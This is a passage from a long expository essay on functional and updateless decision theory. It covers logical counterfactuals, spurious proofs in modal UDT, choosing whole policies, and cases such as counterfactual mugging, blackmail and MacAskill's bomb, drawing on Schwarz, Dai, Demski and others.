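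Conditioning also brings back the correlation between smoking and the lesion, as it did in Kollin's proposal. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* considers repairing this by counting only what an agent's output implies about the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so the agent could ignore it. The essay then changes the example so that the lesion is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether the agent has it and, if so, damages the agent's health and makes the agent more likely to smoke. The output "refrain" is evidence that the algorithm did not do this, so under the repaired theory the agent should refrain, although smoking is still harmless.

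### Agents that look for proofs

An agent who knows her own program could also search for proofs of statements of the form "if I output *a*, I receive *u*" and output the act with the best result. This can fail because in logic an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose she is choosing between the two bills, with no twin involved, and finds a proof of "if I output 'take the $100', I receive nothing". She therefore takes the $1. The statement is then true because she does not output "take the $100".

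Researchers call such a proof spurious. Löb's theorem implies that spurious proofs exist for some simple agent designs, and the agent may find one before finding anything better. *Pragmatic FDT* alludes to such traps, in which finding a useful connection amounts to proving that you take an inferior act.

Demski points to a more careful design, called modal UDT, as a toy model that makes it more credible that something like FDT can be made precise. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she checks her acts in a fixed order and outputs the first one she can prove would bring about that outcome. With only two bills to choose from, she takes the $100.

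Fiona may take the $1 if we add her twin. In this simplified, invented example, the predictor is perfect, so the twin wins either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and she sends it all to Fiona. Both of them use modal UDT. Logicians can calculate what such agents do level by level. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at all the levels below. The outputs eventually stop changing, and the final ones are the agents' actual outputs. Suppose that "take the $100" comes first on Fiona's list of acts and "both boxes" comes first on her twin's.

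| Level | Twin's output | Fiona's output | Fiona receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both boxes | Take the $100 | $1,100 |
| 1 | One box | Take the $1 | $1,000,001 |
| 2 and above | One box | Take the $1 | $1,000,001 |

1. At level 0, each of them can prove anything, so each outputs the first act on her list.
2. At level 1, the twin can't prove that taking both boxes brings $1,000,000, because at level 0 it brought $1,000. She hasn't yet taken one box, so "if I take one box, I receive $1,000,000" is true by default, and she takes one box. Fiona is hoping for $1,000,100. At level 0 the $100 brought her only $1,100, so she takes the $1, which she hasn't tried.
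3. From level 2 on, neither bill can be proved to bring $1,000,100. The next best outcome is $1,000,001, and the $1 has brought it every time Fiona has taken it. She takes the $1 again, and nothing changes after that.

So Fiona gives up $99. She can prove that if she took the $100, her twin would take both boxes. The proof is spurious, but it links the answers to two different problems in the way Schwarz feared. She can't correct it by proving that her twin takes one box, because that proof would have to assume that the system they both reason in is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she reasoned in a stronger system that assumed her twin's was consistent, she would take the $100, but then she and her twin would no longer be running the same function.

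If either or both lists of acts were reversed, she would also take the $100. Modal UDT therefore gives a definite answer to the question about P and P′, but that answer can depend on the order in which a programmer happened to list the acts.

### Close worlds and contaminated worlds

Philosophers often explain ordinary suppositions in terms of possible worlds. To work out what would have happened if you had struck the match, they consider what happens in the worlds most like ours in which you do strike it. Kocurek cites several accounts that add impossible worlds, in which one contradiction can be true without everything else being true. In one such world, FDT outputs "two boxes" for Newcomb's problem and no box contains a round square, so these accounts avoid explosion.

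Whether the answer to P′ changes then depends on what makes a world close to ours. If the closest world is the one where the fewest facts differ, FDT gives a different answer to P there and the same answers to everything else. But the predictor's forecast also stays the same, so Fiona takes both boxes. If the closest world is instead the one that preserves general rules, including the rule that good predictors forecast correctly, the forecast changes as it should. But other answers may change too, since a single rule generates them all. FDT needs a ranking of worlds that preserves the rule about predictors but allows exactly one exception to the rule that generates FDT's answers. A philosopher could define closeness that way, but only by assuming in advance that the other answers stay the same.

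*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post written no earlier than August 2025, comes close to asking Schwarz's question in his terms. It asks what changes if we imagine that FDT recommends two-boxing. FDT might become a function "differing exactly in this one input" or use a different procedure altogether, the name "FDT" might refer to something else, or the laws of logic might change. The post lists similar options for the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, including that addition works normally except for this one pair of numbers. Even this small change has effects elsewhere. Adding 1047 to 6288 and then adding 1 still gives 7336, so it now matters how you group the numbers.

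The post then makes use of explosion. Everything is provable in a world where FDT gives an output other than its actual one, but in the world where it gives its actual output, some statements, such as 0 = 1, have no proof. If an agent could identify the *contaminated* worlds, those in which everything is provable, and discard them, only the act that FDT really recommends would be left. Logicians use a related idea when they show that a system of axioms is consistent by finding one statement that the axioms don't prove.

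The author says that the idea probably won't work as it stands. Nobody has written FDT down as a system of axioms, and an agent who fails to prove that a world is consistent hasn't shown that the world is contaminated. Gödel and Turing also established general limits on such proofs.

Even if an agent could carry out the test, it wouldn't help her choose well. A function might always output whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Any world in which it outputs something else is contaminated, so its actual output passes the test however bad the act is. The same would be true if Fiona took the $1 because of the arrow in her graph. FDT is supposed to select an act by comparing what different outputs would be worth, but the test rules out all but one of the worlds FDT needs to compare. The test removes the question about P′ only by stopping the agent from considering any other answer to P.

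### Is there a right answer to find?

Some writers regard this as unfinished work. Wei Dai lists the definition of logical counterfactuals among several open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, and writes that as far as he knows nobody has definitively solved any of them. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, is much more pessimistic, arguing that there is no fact about how one mathematical function would differ if another gave an output that it necessarily doesn't give. On this view, because a predictor's program is unlikely to be an exact copy of Fiona's, there is no fact about what it would have forecast if her function had output "two boxes", and so FDT recommends nothing even in Newcomb's problem. The essay makes an exception only for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated.

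According to the essay, defenders of FDT need a measure of how similar two algorithms are. The measure can't be the correlation between their outputs, because FDT is meant to differ from EDT. It also can't depend on irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes. The essay expresses doubt that any such measure exists, and says that calling this an unsolved problem isn't enough when every recommendation depends on the solution.

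Several readers answered that other theories are no better off. One wrote that Pearl's definitions of causation are ultimately circular, and another asked whether there is any fact about which possible world is closest to ours. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT agents also imagine something impossible, since they change their act while holding the output of their decision function fixed. Schwarz denies this, because when he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function outputs "one box" too. Causal suppositions can be vague, as the readers say, but this rarely affects a choice as simple as the one between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. On the linked-answers reading of FDT, a very weak connection can decide that choice.

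*Pragmatic FDT*, a reply to the essay, has an agent treat another process as matching hers only if she can construct a translation between the two and test it, for example by trying many inputs to find one where they don't match. This handles the bills well. Fiona still takes the larger bill when we vary the sums, but her twin switches from one box to two when we lower the predictor's accuracy to that of a coin toss. It is hard to see what translation would make these patterns match, so Fiona has no reason to link the answers. She can still treat a twin in a slightly different room as matching her, because the translation may ignore small differences.

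But the tests compare only the two processes' actual outputs. They can't show what one would have done if the other had given an output it never gives, which is the fact the essay says is missing. The reply accepts as legitimate that agents who are better or worse at finding translations will reach different decisions. It also admits that its agent fails against a predictor who rewards her for choosing her second-best option.

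One commenter on the essay tries to derive the link between twins from proof alone. Suppose you are in a red room, your twin is in a blue one, and FDT outputs "cooperate" for your situation. If you take a complete record of that calculation and swap the words "red" and "blue" throughout, every step is still correct, and the record now shows FDT cooperating in your twin's situation. This links the twins' answers without a separate assumption that the colour of the room is irrelevant. No swap of this kind turns the choice between the bills into Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't link the answers to those two problems.

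This is close to what a defender wants, but like the summary of the problem, it fails if your twin stands to win a cent more than you do. The two calculations then contain different numbers, so a step that is correct in one may be wrong in the other. If the proof was your only reason for linking the two answers, you should defect.

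## Does choosing a whole policy remove the objection?

So far Fiona has supposed one answer at a time and then had to work out what would happen to the others. In the version of functional decision theory (FDT) that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she would compare whole policies, each specifying an act for every observation she might make. They say in a footnote that this makes a difference in certain dilemmas with several agents, but not in the dilemmas their paper discusses. It also matters for Schwarz's question, because if P and P′ differ only in what the agent has observed, any policy Fiona supposes already includes an answer to both.

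### Two copies with different numbers

The idea of choosing a whole policy comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent still considers possibilities that her observations rule out. She uses an observation only to identify which response is needed, and she judges that response by her initial probabilities.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out two versions. In the original, UDT1, an agent receives an input *X* and considers each possible output *Y*. A function *M*, her "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of each course of events *E* if she were to output *Y* on receiving *X*. She chooses the output with the highest expected utility:

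$$\mathrm{EU}_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

In the later version, UDT1.1, she sets her input aside and considers each complete mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

$$\mathrm{EU}(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Once she has found the best mapping, she looks up her actual input and gives the output listed for it. *M* serves the same purpose as Fiona's graph in FDT, and McAllister notes that Dai doesn't explain precisely how *M* works.

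Dai made the change in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). He writes that he had assumed an agent who found the best output for each input would thereby find the best mapping, until he came across an apparent counterexample. In the example, someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy knows her own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each receives $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

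Under UDT1, the copy with number 1 has to ask what the other copy would do if their shared function output A for the input "1". This is in effect Schwarz's question, eight years before he asked it, since the copies have different inputs. None of the obvious replies helps her:

- If the two answers always match, A and B are both worth nothing.
- If the two answers always differ, A and B are both worth $10.
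- If the other answer stays fixed and she has no idea what it is, A and B are both worth $5.

Whichever reply is right, neither she nor the other copy has a reason to prefer one option over the other. If they both break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing.

Under UDT1.1, the copies compare four mappings. Two give them different options and are each worth $20 in total, and the other two are worth nothing. There is still a tie, but it is now between the two $20 mappings. If both copies settle on "A for 1, B for 2", they choose different options and collect their money.

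A defender of UDT1 could give the copies an *M* that makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A. The copies would then succeed without comparing mappings, but only because whoever picked those probabilities had already solved the problem for them.

### The two days as a single choice

Yudkowsky and Soares don't write out the policy version of FDT, but one can adapt equation (4) to it by replacing the single act with a policy *π*:

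$$\pi^{*}=\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G})=\pi)\big)$$

Fiona then performs the act that *π*\* assigns to her actual observations. She still makes impossible suppositions, since her function outputs only one policy for her *P* and *G*, but each supposition is now about a whole policy instead of a single act.

In the two-day example, nobody has predicted her choice today, and tomorrow she faces the standard Newcomb problem. When she chose act by act, a slight suspicion that her answers were linked was enough to make her leave today's $1,000. Her beliefs and goals are the same at the start of both days, so one policy covers both. Leaving out today's coin-toss box as before, she has four to choose from:

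| Policy | Gain today | Gain tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes today, one tomorrow | $1,000 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| One box on both days | $0 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes on both days | $1,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| One box today, both tomorrow | $0 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

She takes both boxes today and one box tomorrow. Each row specifies both answers, so she doesn't need to estimate the chance that tomorrow's answer would follow today's. Her prior opinion of herself doesn't matter either. Leaving the $1,000 was self-consistent when she chose one act at a time, but it gives her a lower total when she chooses a whole policy.

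The policy in the top row is best because each day's gain depends only on that day's act. Whenever payoffs separate like this, the best policy combines the best act for each problem. In Dai's example they don't separate, because whether the copies get their $20 depends on both answers together, and an agent who compares policies takes that into account. When an agent chooses a whole policy, a payoff in one problem can affect which act is best in another only if something in the world connects the two problems, such as a predictor or a second copy.

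The policy version also gives the published answers for the transparent boxes, where the forecast is about what Fiona would do on seeing box B full. Her four policies are worth:

- $990,010 if she takes one box when B is full and both when it is empty;
- $990,000 if she always takes one box;
- $11,000 if she always takes both;
- $10,010 if she takes both when B is full and one when it is empty.

Under the best policy, she takes both boxes if she sees that B is empty, and she no longer has to assume that her choice for a full box stays fixed.

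Choosing a whole policy also gives a good result in the gym case, which was a problem for strictly separate answers. Fiona observes her attendance so far, so a single policy covers every session, and going until she is fit is worth far more than never going.

Choosing a policy therefore differs from choosing one answer while holding the others fixed. Suppose that Dai's two copies each have a left and a right button. Each gets $100 if both press left, $200 if both press right, and nothing if they press different buttons. A copy who expects the other to press left, and holds that answer fixed, should press left too. The other copy can reason the same way, so they may end up with $100 each. If they instead compare policies that both would follow, they both press right.

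### Whose money does the policy maximise?

Choosing a whole policy might also help twins in slightly different rooms. Suppose one twin is in a red room and the other in a blue one, and their starting beliefs are alike. A policy can assign an act to each colour. If both follow the policy "cooperate in either room", each gets $1,000,000. If both follow "defect in the red room, cooperate in the blue one", the twin in the red room gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing, an average of $500,500. If the twins choose as though neither knew which room she would be in, they both cooperate.

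But suppose Fiona has always known that she would be in the red room, and wants money only for herself. Then the best policy for her is the one that gives the red room's occupant $1,001,000. Her twin prefers the reverse policy. Each follows her preferred policy in her own room, so both defect.

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this sort of difficulty among its open problems. UDT assumes that an agent's values don't refer to herself in particular, although people's values seem to. Someone who wants *her own* bank balance to grow may want one policy before she learns which copy she is and another afterwards. Dai's copies avoid the problem only because they always receive equal amounts.

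### Paying after the coin has landed

An agent who chooses a policy by her original probabilities lets possibilities she has since ruled out affect what she does. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives Fiona $10,000, provided she predicts that Fiona would have paid her $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, she asks Fiona for the $100. Fiona knows all this and knows that the predictor is honest. For simplicity, suppose the predictor is also never wrong. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

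- A policy of paying on tails is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.
- A policy of refusing is worth nothing.

So Fiona pays, even though she knows that the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing in return. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the result as given and keeps her $100. Fiona would pay even if she had originally given heads a chance of only 1 in 100, because paying would still have been worth $100 − $99 = $1 in expectation.

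Fiona would also pay if she chose act by act with equation (4), because her sums would still include the possibility that the coin landed heads. A defender therefore can't avoid this case simply by having her choose acts instead of policies.

The $10,000 depends on Fiona's answer to the problem she faces, so this isn't quite the kind of case Schwarz objected to. Still, anyone who finds it absurd for her to give up $99 for the sake of Newcomb's problem in another city may think it little better to give up $100 for a prize she could have won only if the coin had landed the other way. Her twin at least receives the winnings in the first case, while nobody receives the $10,000 in the second. The defence is that the predictor responds to Fiona's answer, whereas her twin doesn't respond to her choice of bill, and that before the toss she would gladly have signed a contract to pay. In discussing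 the transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had.

Comparing policies also takes a lot of computation. With two acts available and *n* possible observations, an agent has 2 to the power *n* policies. A series of twenty yes-or-no observations has 1,048,576 possible outcomes, so the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits. Any real agent has to take shortcuts, which brings back Kollin's difficulty about twins who take different shortcuts.

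The agent's choice also depends on how much mathematics she has done before choosing a policy. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, treating even as heads and odd as tails. If Fiona works out that the digit is odd before she compares policies, she assigns probability zero to an even digit and refuses to pay. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski suggests a way around this. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by treating them like bets. She then uses it to pick a policy for how to use the inductor's later results. Demski shows that this handles several problems that had seemed to require ignoring mathematical knowledge, but he doubts it will yield many of the insights he would want from a real solution.

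When Fiona conditioned on unproved answers in the problem with the bills, she could avoid the $1 by first working out that FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She loses that protection if she fixes her policy before working this out and the policy doesn't also cover her twin.

### Agents with other beliefs or other goals

A policy covers every observation, but only for one starting set of beliefs, one graph and one utility function. No single policy covers Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, because people with the lesion and people without it have different utility functions. Even if Fiona chooses a policy for people with the lesion, she must still decide whether the function would have output something different for people without it.

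The choice between the bills depends on the goals and beliefs that Fiona and her twin started with. They both want Fiona to have as much money as possible. If they also started with the same beliefs and have only seen different things since, a single policy covers both the bills and Newcomb's problem. The best policy, worth $990,100, is to take the $100 when choosing between the bills and to take one box in Newcomb's problem, so the objection disappears.

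Now suppose that Fiona and her twin have the same decision function but began with different beliefs. The twin's policy is then the function's output for a different input. When Fiona supposes that the function outputs a policy of taking the $100 for her own starting beliefs, she must again ask whether its output for her twin's starting beliefs would change. Even a slight chance that her twin would switch to two-boxing is enough to make her take the $1. Schwarz's example requires only two different inputs, and real people rarely start from exactly the same beliefs.

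The same applies to one person whose tastes change. Fiona's policy of going to the gym covers her later sessions only while she values fitness and skipping a session as she does now. If she comes to hate the gym next month, her later self will have a different utility function, and today's policy won't settle what she does then.

A defender could go further and have agents choose the entire function, with an answer for every set of beliefs and goals. But somebody's goals have to determine which function is best. Dai also posed a harder version of his problem, in which two otherwise identical agents want different things. Each chooses C or D. If they choose alike, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets $5 and the one who chose C gets $4. If each agent ranks functions by her own payoff, she will prefer one that outputs D for her and C for the other. Each then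 follows the function she prefers, so both choose D and get nothing.

They could rank functions by their combined payoff instead. This leaves a tie, which they can break as Dai's original copies did. But an agent who ranks functions this way no longer simply pursues her own goals, as expected utility theory tells her to. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* says game theory under this approach is generally more confusing than anything CDT agents face.

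### Supposing something about oneself

In all these versions of FDT, the agent supposes something about a function that other people may also be computing. Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose that she herself is the kind of agent who chooses A in P. That alone implies nothing about her choice in P′. But Fiona can extend the supposition to a whole policy, and suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes today and one tomorrow. This supposition is possible, and it specifies a choice for each day.

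It also helps with the bills. If Fiona supposes only that *she* is different, she has no reason to think someone in another city would be different too. Her twin still takes one box, and Fiona takes the $100. She can still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studied her and would presumably have forecast differently if she had been a different kind of agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the same reasoning leaves her twin's choice unchanged, so Fiona defects. To cooperate, she would have to suppose that both she and her twin were different. She would then need to know which other people to include in that supposition, which is the question she was trying to avoid.

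Yudkowsky and Soares consider another variant, FDT′. An agent who follows it works out how much utility she would achieve with each decision function in a set, then does what the best one would do. The set doesn't include her own function, which carries out this search. They reject FDT′ because it doesn't free her from impossible suppositions. But it has an advantage for Schwarz's question that they don't discuss. Each function in the set comes with an answer to every problem, so she doesn't have to ask what it would output for P′.

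Fiona's choice then depends on which functions are in the set. Suppose there are only two, one that always takes everything on offer and one that always leaves the smaller sum behind. Over her two days, the first is worth $12,000 and the second $990,000, so she leaves today's $1,000. If we add a function that leaves the smaller sum only when somebody has predicted the choice, it is worth $991,000, and she takes the money. With a small set, she has to accept or reject answers to different problems together. If the set contains every function except her own, she can combine any answer to one problem with any answer to another, much as she can with policies.

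### Binding and dispositions

Some philosophers reach similar theories by asking what an agent should commit herself to. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as EDT recommends. Instead, they argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor has filled it. After some discussion, many agreed that the same argument supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking two.

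Schwarz uses "committing" for what Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne call *binding*. An agent who binds herself effectively turns her future self into an automaton that carries out her plan. Schwarz thinks it is uncontroversial that she should bind herself to one-boxing if she knows about Newcomb's problem before the prediction and can do so. She will then take one box, but on his view she won't be *deciding* to. In the usual version she learns of the prediction too late, so she would have to bind herself in advance to one-boxing in any Newcomb problem she might meet. Schwarz cites Wolfgang Spohn as endorsing this.

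In one family of decision theories, an agent deliberately chooses the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Schwarz's examples include FDT, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a "cohesive expected utility theory" that Christopher Meacham considers. On Meacham's theory, roughly, an agent follows the complete strategy that looked best given her initial beliefs. David Gauthier, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners, argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

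The proposals differ in what the agent varies when she compares her options, and therefore in what determines her answer to P′:

| Proposal | What the agent varies | What determines the answer to P′ |
|---|---|---|
| FDT, act by act | One output of the function | Her graph |
| FDT with policies | An output for every observation | The policy, or her graph if P′ involves other beliefs or goals |
| Schwarz's suggestion | What kind of agent she is in P | What else such an agent would choose |
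| FDT′ | Her whole decision function | The function she is considering |
| Fisher and Gauthier | A disposition | Which choices belong to the same disposition |
| Meacham | A complete strategy | The strategy |

Under Meacham's theory, as under the policy version of FDT, Fiona gets the $1,000 today if her strategies can treat the two days differently. Under Fisher's and Gauthier's views, whether she does depends on how broad a disposition is.

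### Does one disposition bring others with it?

Schwarz describes a case in which an agent's disposition in one problem pays off in another. In Newcomb's Revenge, as in the original Newcomb problem, she can take just an opaque box or also take a transparent box that holds $1,000. But here a demon has tried to detect what she would do in the original problem. If he concluded that she would take both boxes there, he put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise he left it empty. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so if the demon judged them correctly, people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz concludes that we can't say which disposition is better to have without more information about the world.

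An agent who chooses a policy takes this into account. Suppose that Fiona originally thought she was equally likely to face either problem, and that the demon, like the predictor, is right 99% of the time. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem gains her $979,000 if she faces that problem, but costs her $980,000 if she faces Newcomb's Revenge. She therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even when she can see that she is facing it. This is the kind of cross-problem payoff Schwarz described in 2018, but it involves no doubtful arrow, because the demon really does base his decision on her answer to Newcomb's problem.

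A reader commented on the post that demons like this are rare, whereas people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust. The reader regards one-boxing as a form of trustworthiness, in which you accept the large reward of being trusted and forgo the small extra gain. This suggests that the disposition to take one box is part of a broader trait that also leads people to repay loans and keep promises. Someone replied that real people already care about integrity, their reputation and other people's welfare, so considering only money may make Newcomb-like problems look more common than they are.

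Suppose traits of this kind do come in bundles, and Fiona can only be either grasping or restrained. Over the two days, being grasping is worth $12,000 and being restrained is worth $990,000. Restraint is better for her, but it requires leaving today's $1,000. A theory that tells her to act on the best available disposition then recommends leaving the money because of what restraint will earn tomorrow.

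This is easier to accept than the same advice from FDT on the linked-answers reading. Psychologists can study which traits go together by checking whether people who leave small sums behind in one setting also do so in others, but no such study could test an arrow in Fiona's graph. If Fiona's character is that inflexible, she loses the $1,000 because of a limitation she would be glad to be rid of.

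But it is odd to call her so inflexible while she is wondering whether to make an exception. She has noticed that nobody predicted today's choice but somebody has predicted tomorrow's. If she can act on that difference, she can have the disposition to leave the smaller sum *only when someone has predicted her choice*, which is worth $991,000. A disposition theorist who ignores this option must explain why dispositions should be defined so broadly. If the theorist instead allows every distinction that an agent can observe and act on, they are in effect evaluating policies, and Fiona takes the $1,000.

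## May an act be recommended because it affects which problems an agent faces?

Schwarz's question about P and P′ concerns an agent who counts what she would earn in another problem. Most of the public argument about functional decision theory (FDT) has been about a different kind of gain. An agent who would refuse to pay a blackmailer receives fewer threats, and defenders of FDT count this in favour of refusing. Critics find that reasoning absurd once a threat has arrived.

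### A demand for one dollar

In an example from Schwarz, Stormy has learned of an indiscretion of Donald's and is thinking of blackmailing him. If he refuses to pay and exposes her, his secret comes out too and they both suffer, so once she has made the threat, he is better off paying. Stormy can work this out, so she makes the threat. If she had known he would refuse, she would not have threatened him.

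Schwarz then supposes that the blackmailer wants only $1 and that disclosure would ruin you. He thinks you should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's advice to refuse insane. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers seldom threaten people who refuse, but you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you choose now can change that. Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people react, though not infallible, so an FDT agent can still be blackmailed. You are also certain that nothing similar will ever happen to you again, so refusing won't deter anyone in future.

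Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case of this kind. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish incriminating information about both herself and Fiona, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. The blackmailer runs it, and so sends Fiona a letter, only if she predicts that Fiona would pay on receiving one. Agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) pay, but Fiona refuses.

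In Fiona's graph, the blackmailer's prediction depends on what her function outputs when she sees a letter, and the prediction determines whether she sees one. If no letter comes, she acts on a different output, the one for the observation "no letter". She refuses so that no letter will come, but strictly speaking, that outcome belongs to another decision problem. She can still count its payoff without assuming a doubtful arrow between the two outputs, because the blackmailer responds to the output she is choosing, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

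How reliable the blackmailer has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Let *D* be the demand and *H* the harm from disclosure. Suppose the blackmailer threatens people who would pay with probability *a* and people who would refuse with probability *b*. A payer expects to lose *aD* and a refuser expects to lose *bH*, so FDT recommends refusing when

$$bH<aD,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{b}{a}<\frac{D}{H}$$

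Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona refuses, even when she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They say she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. But refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

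James, the commenter who compared thought experiments to unit tests, thought Schwarz had made a major mistake about this. He argued that if there is some chance that the blackmailer threatens people regardless of how they would respond, FDT recommends paying any demand below an exact threshold. Schwarz replied that FDT would still advise against paying $1 to some highly reliable but fallible blackmailer, and asked whether James disagreed.

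Schwarz and James can both be right. If disclosure would cost Donald $100,000, FDT recommends refusing a $1 demand only if Stormy threatens refusers less than 1/100,000 as often as payers. Suppose she threatens every payer and one refuser in a thousand. Most people would call that extremely reliable, yet refusing costs $100 on average, so Donald should pay the $1 and would be right to pay up to $100. If she threatens only one refuser in a million, refusing costs ten cents on average and he should refuse. So Schwarz's example works only with a blackmailer far more accurate than any human is likely to be. (The words "but extremely reliable" are missing from James's quotation of the conditions, so Schwarz may have added them later.) James's correction shows that FDT doesn't recommend most of the refusals that sound insane, but it does recommend some, and the argument is about those.

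Schwarz also suggests protecting Donald without FDT: if Donald had enough pride that he would rather both he and Stormy suffer than submit, CDT would also recommend refusing. With the sums above, his pride would have to be worth more than $99,999 to him. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. James objects that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, and therefore any standard for judging decision theories. Schwarz's suggestion seems perfectly good for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't help a Donald who has no pride and has just received the threat.

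### Whom to include in the average

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case for FDT on the claim that FDT agents end up with more utility. Whether they do in Blackmail depends on whom we compare. If Stormy threatens every payer and one refuser in a million, each payer loses $1. Refusers lose $100,000 each if we count only people who have received a threat, but ten cents on average if we count everyone she considers threatening.

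Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on the wider average. He would rather compare how agents do in many different situations, regardless of how they got there, and he thinks selfish CDT agents usually do better by that test. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a later post from a series on a book by Arif Ahmed, he argues that comparisons of wealth are relevant only among people who face the same choice.

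His example is a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but nobody would conclude from this that they made better choices.

The answer then depends on what counts as the same choice. Schwarz holds fixed whatever is outside the agent's control, such as the contents of the boxes or the fact that Stormy has made her threat. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose. Defenders of FDT seem to group together everyone who enters the same set-up, whatever they go on to see. Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his own grouping that doesn't already assume CDT, and he thinks the other two camps face the same problem.

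He borrows a case from Frank Arntzenius in which the choice of group hurts EDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Either way, the Red Sox bet is better, because you win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2, so an EDT agent always backs the Red Sox. She loses 70 cents a game on average, while a CDT agent backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Ahmed can reply that each of the EDT agent's bets was the better one given what she had just heard. Someone who refuses in Blackmail can't make even that reply, and has to defend her choice by what happens to people who never received the letter.

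### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case that makes this defence especially uncomfortable. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking that box means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take, and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are happy, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

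MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left because, if your algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have output it too, and there would be no bomb. The calculation is the same as for Blackmail. People who take Right almost always lose $100, and people who take Left die once in a trillion trillion times. Left therefore has the higher expected value unless avoiding that death is worth more than $100 trillion trillion to you.

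MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. Since you can see the bomb, the principle implies that you should pay the $100. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything empirical, and replies that one could state a very similar principle for near-certainty.

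Abram Demski, in comments on MacAskill's critique, compares the person who burns to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. She can complain about her luck, but the bet was still a good one. Demski holds that a decision problem includes a "construction", a specified way of putting agents into the situation, and that the right act is the one that does best given the probabilities at the start. A problem with the bomb and the $100 fee but no predictor would be different, and FDT would recommend Right in it, as every other theory would.

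MacAskill had already replied to a draft of this idea with an example about sandwiches. You used to think you preferred avocado, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado looks better judged by your original beliefs, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that we should use the original beliefs to judge whole policies. By those beliefs, "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "take avocado regardless", and following the better policy means choosing hummus. This answers the sandwich example, where learning more never changes which policy was best, and it gives FDT a clear standard of success. But MacAskill's complaint was that this is the wrong standard for someone who can see the bomb. The comparison with the gambler does little to answer that complaint, because a gambler who has lost has no further choice to make.

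Wei Dai noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, as anyone would. If you then see a bomb in Left, the predictor must have made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and you can take Right without affecting her forecast. On this version, updateless decision theory (UDT) agrees with common sense.

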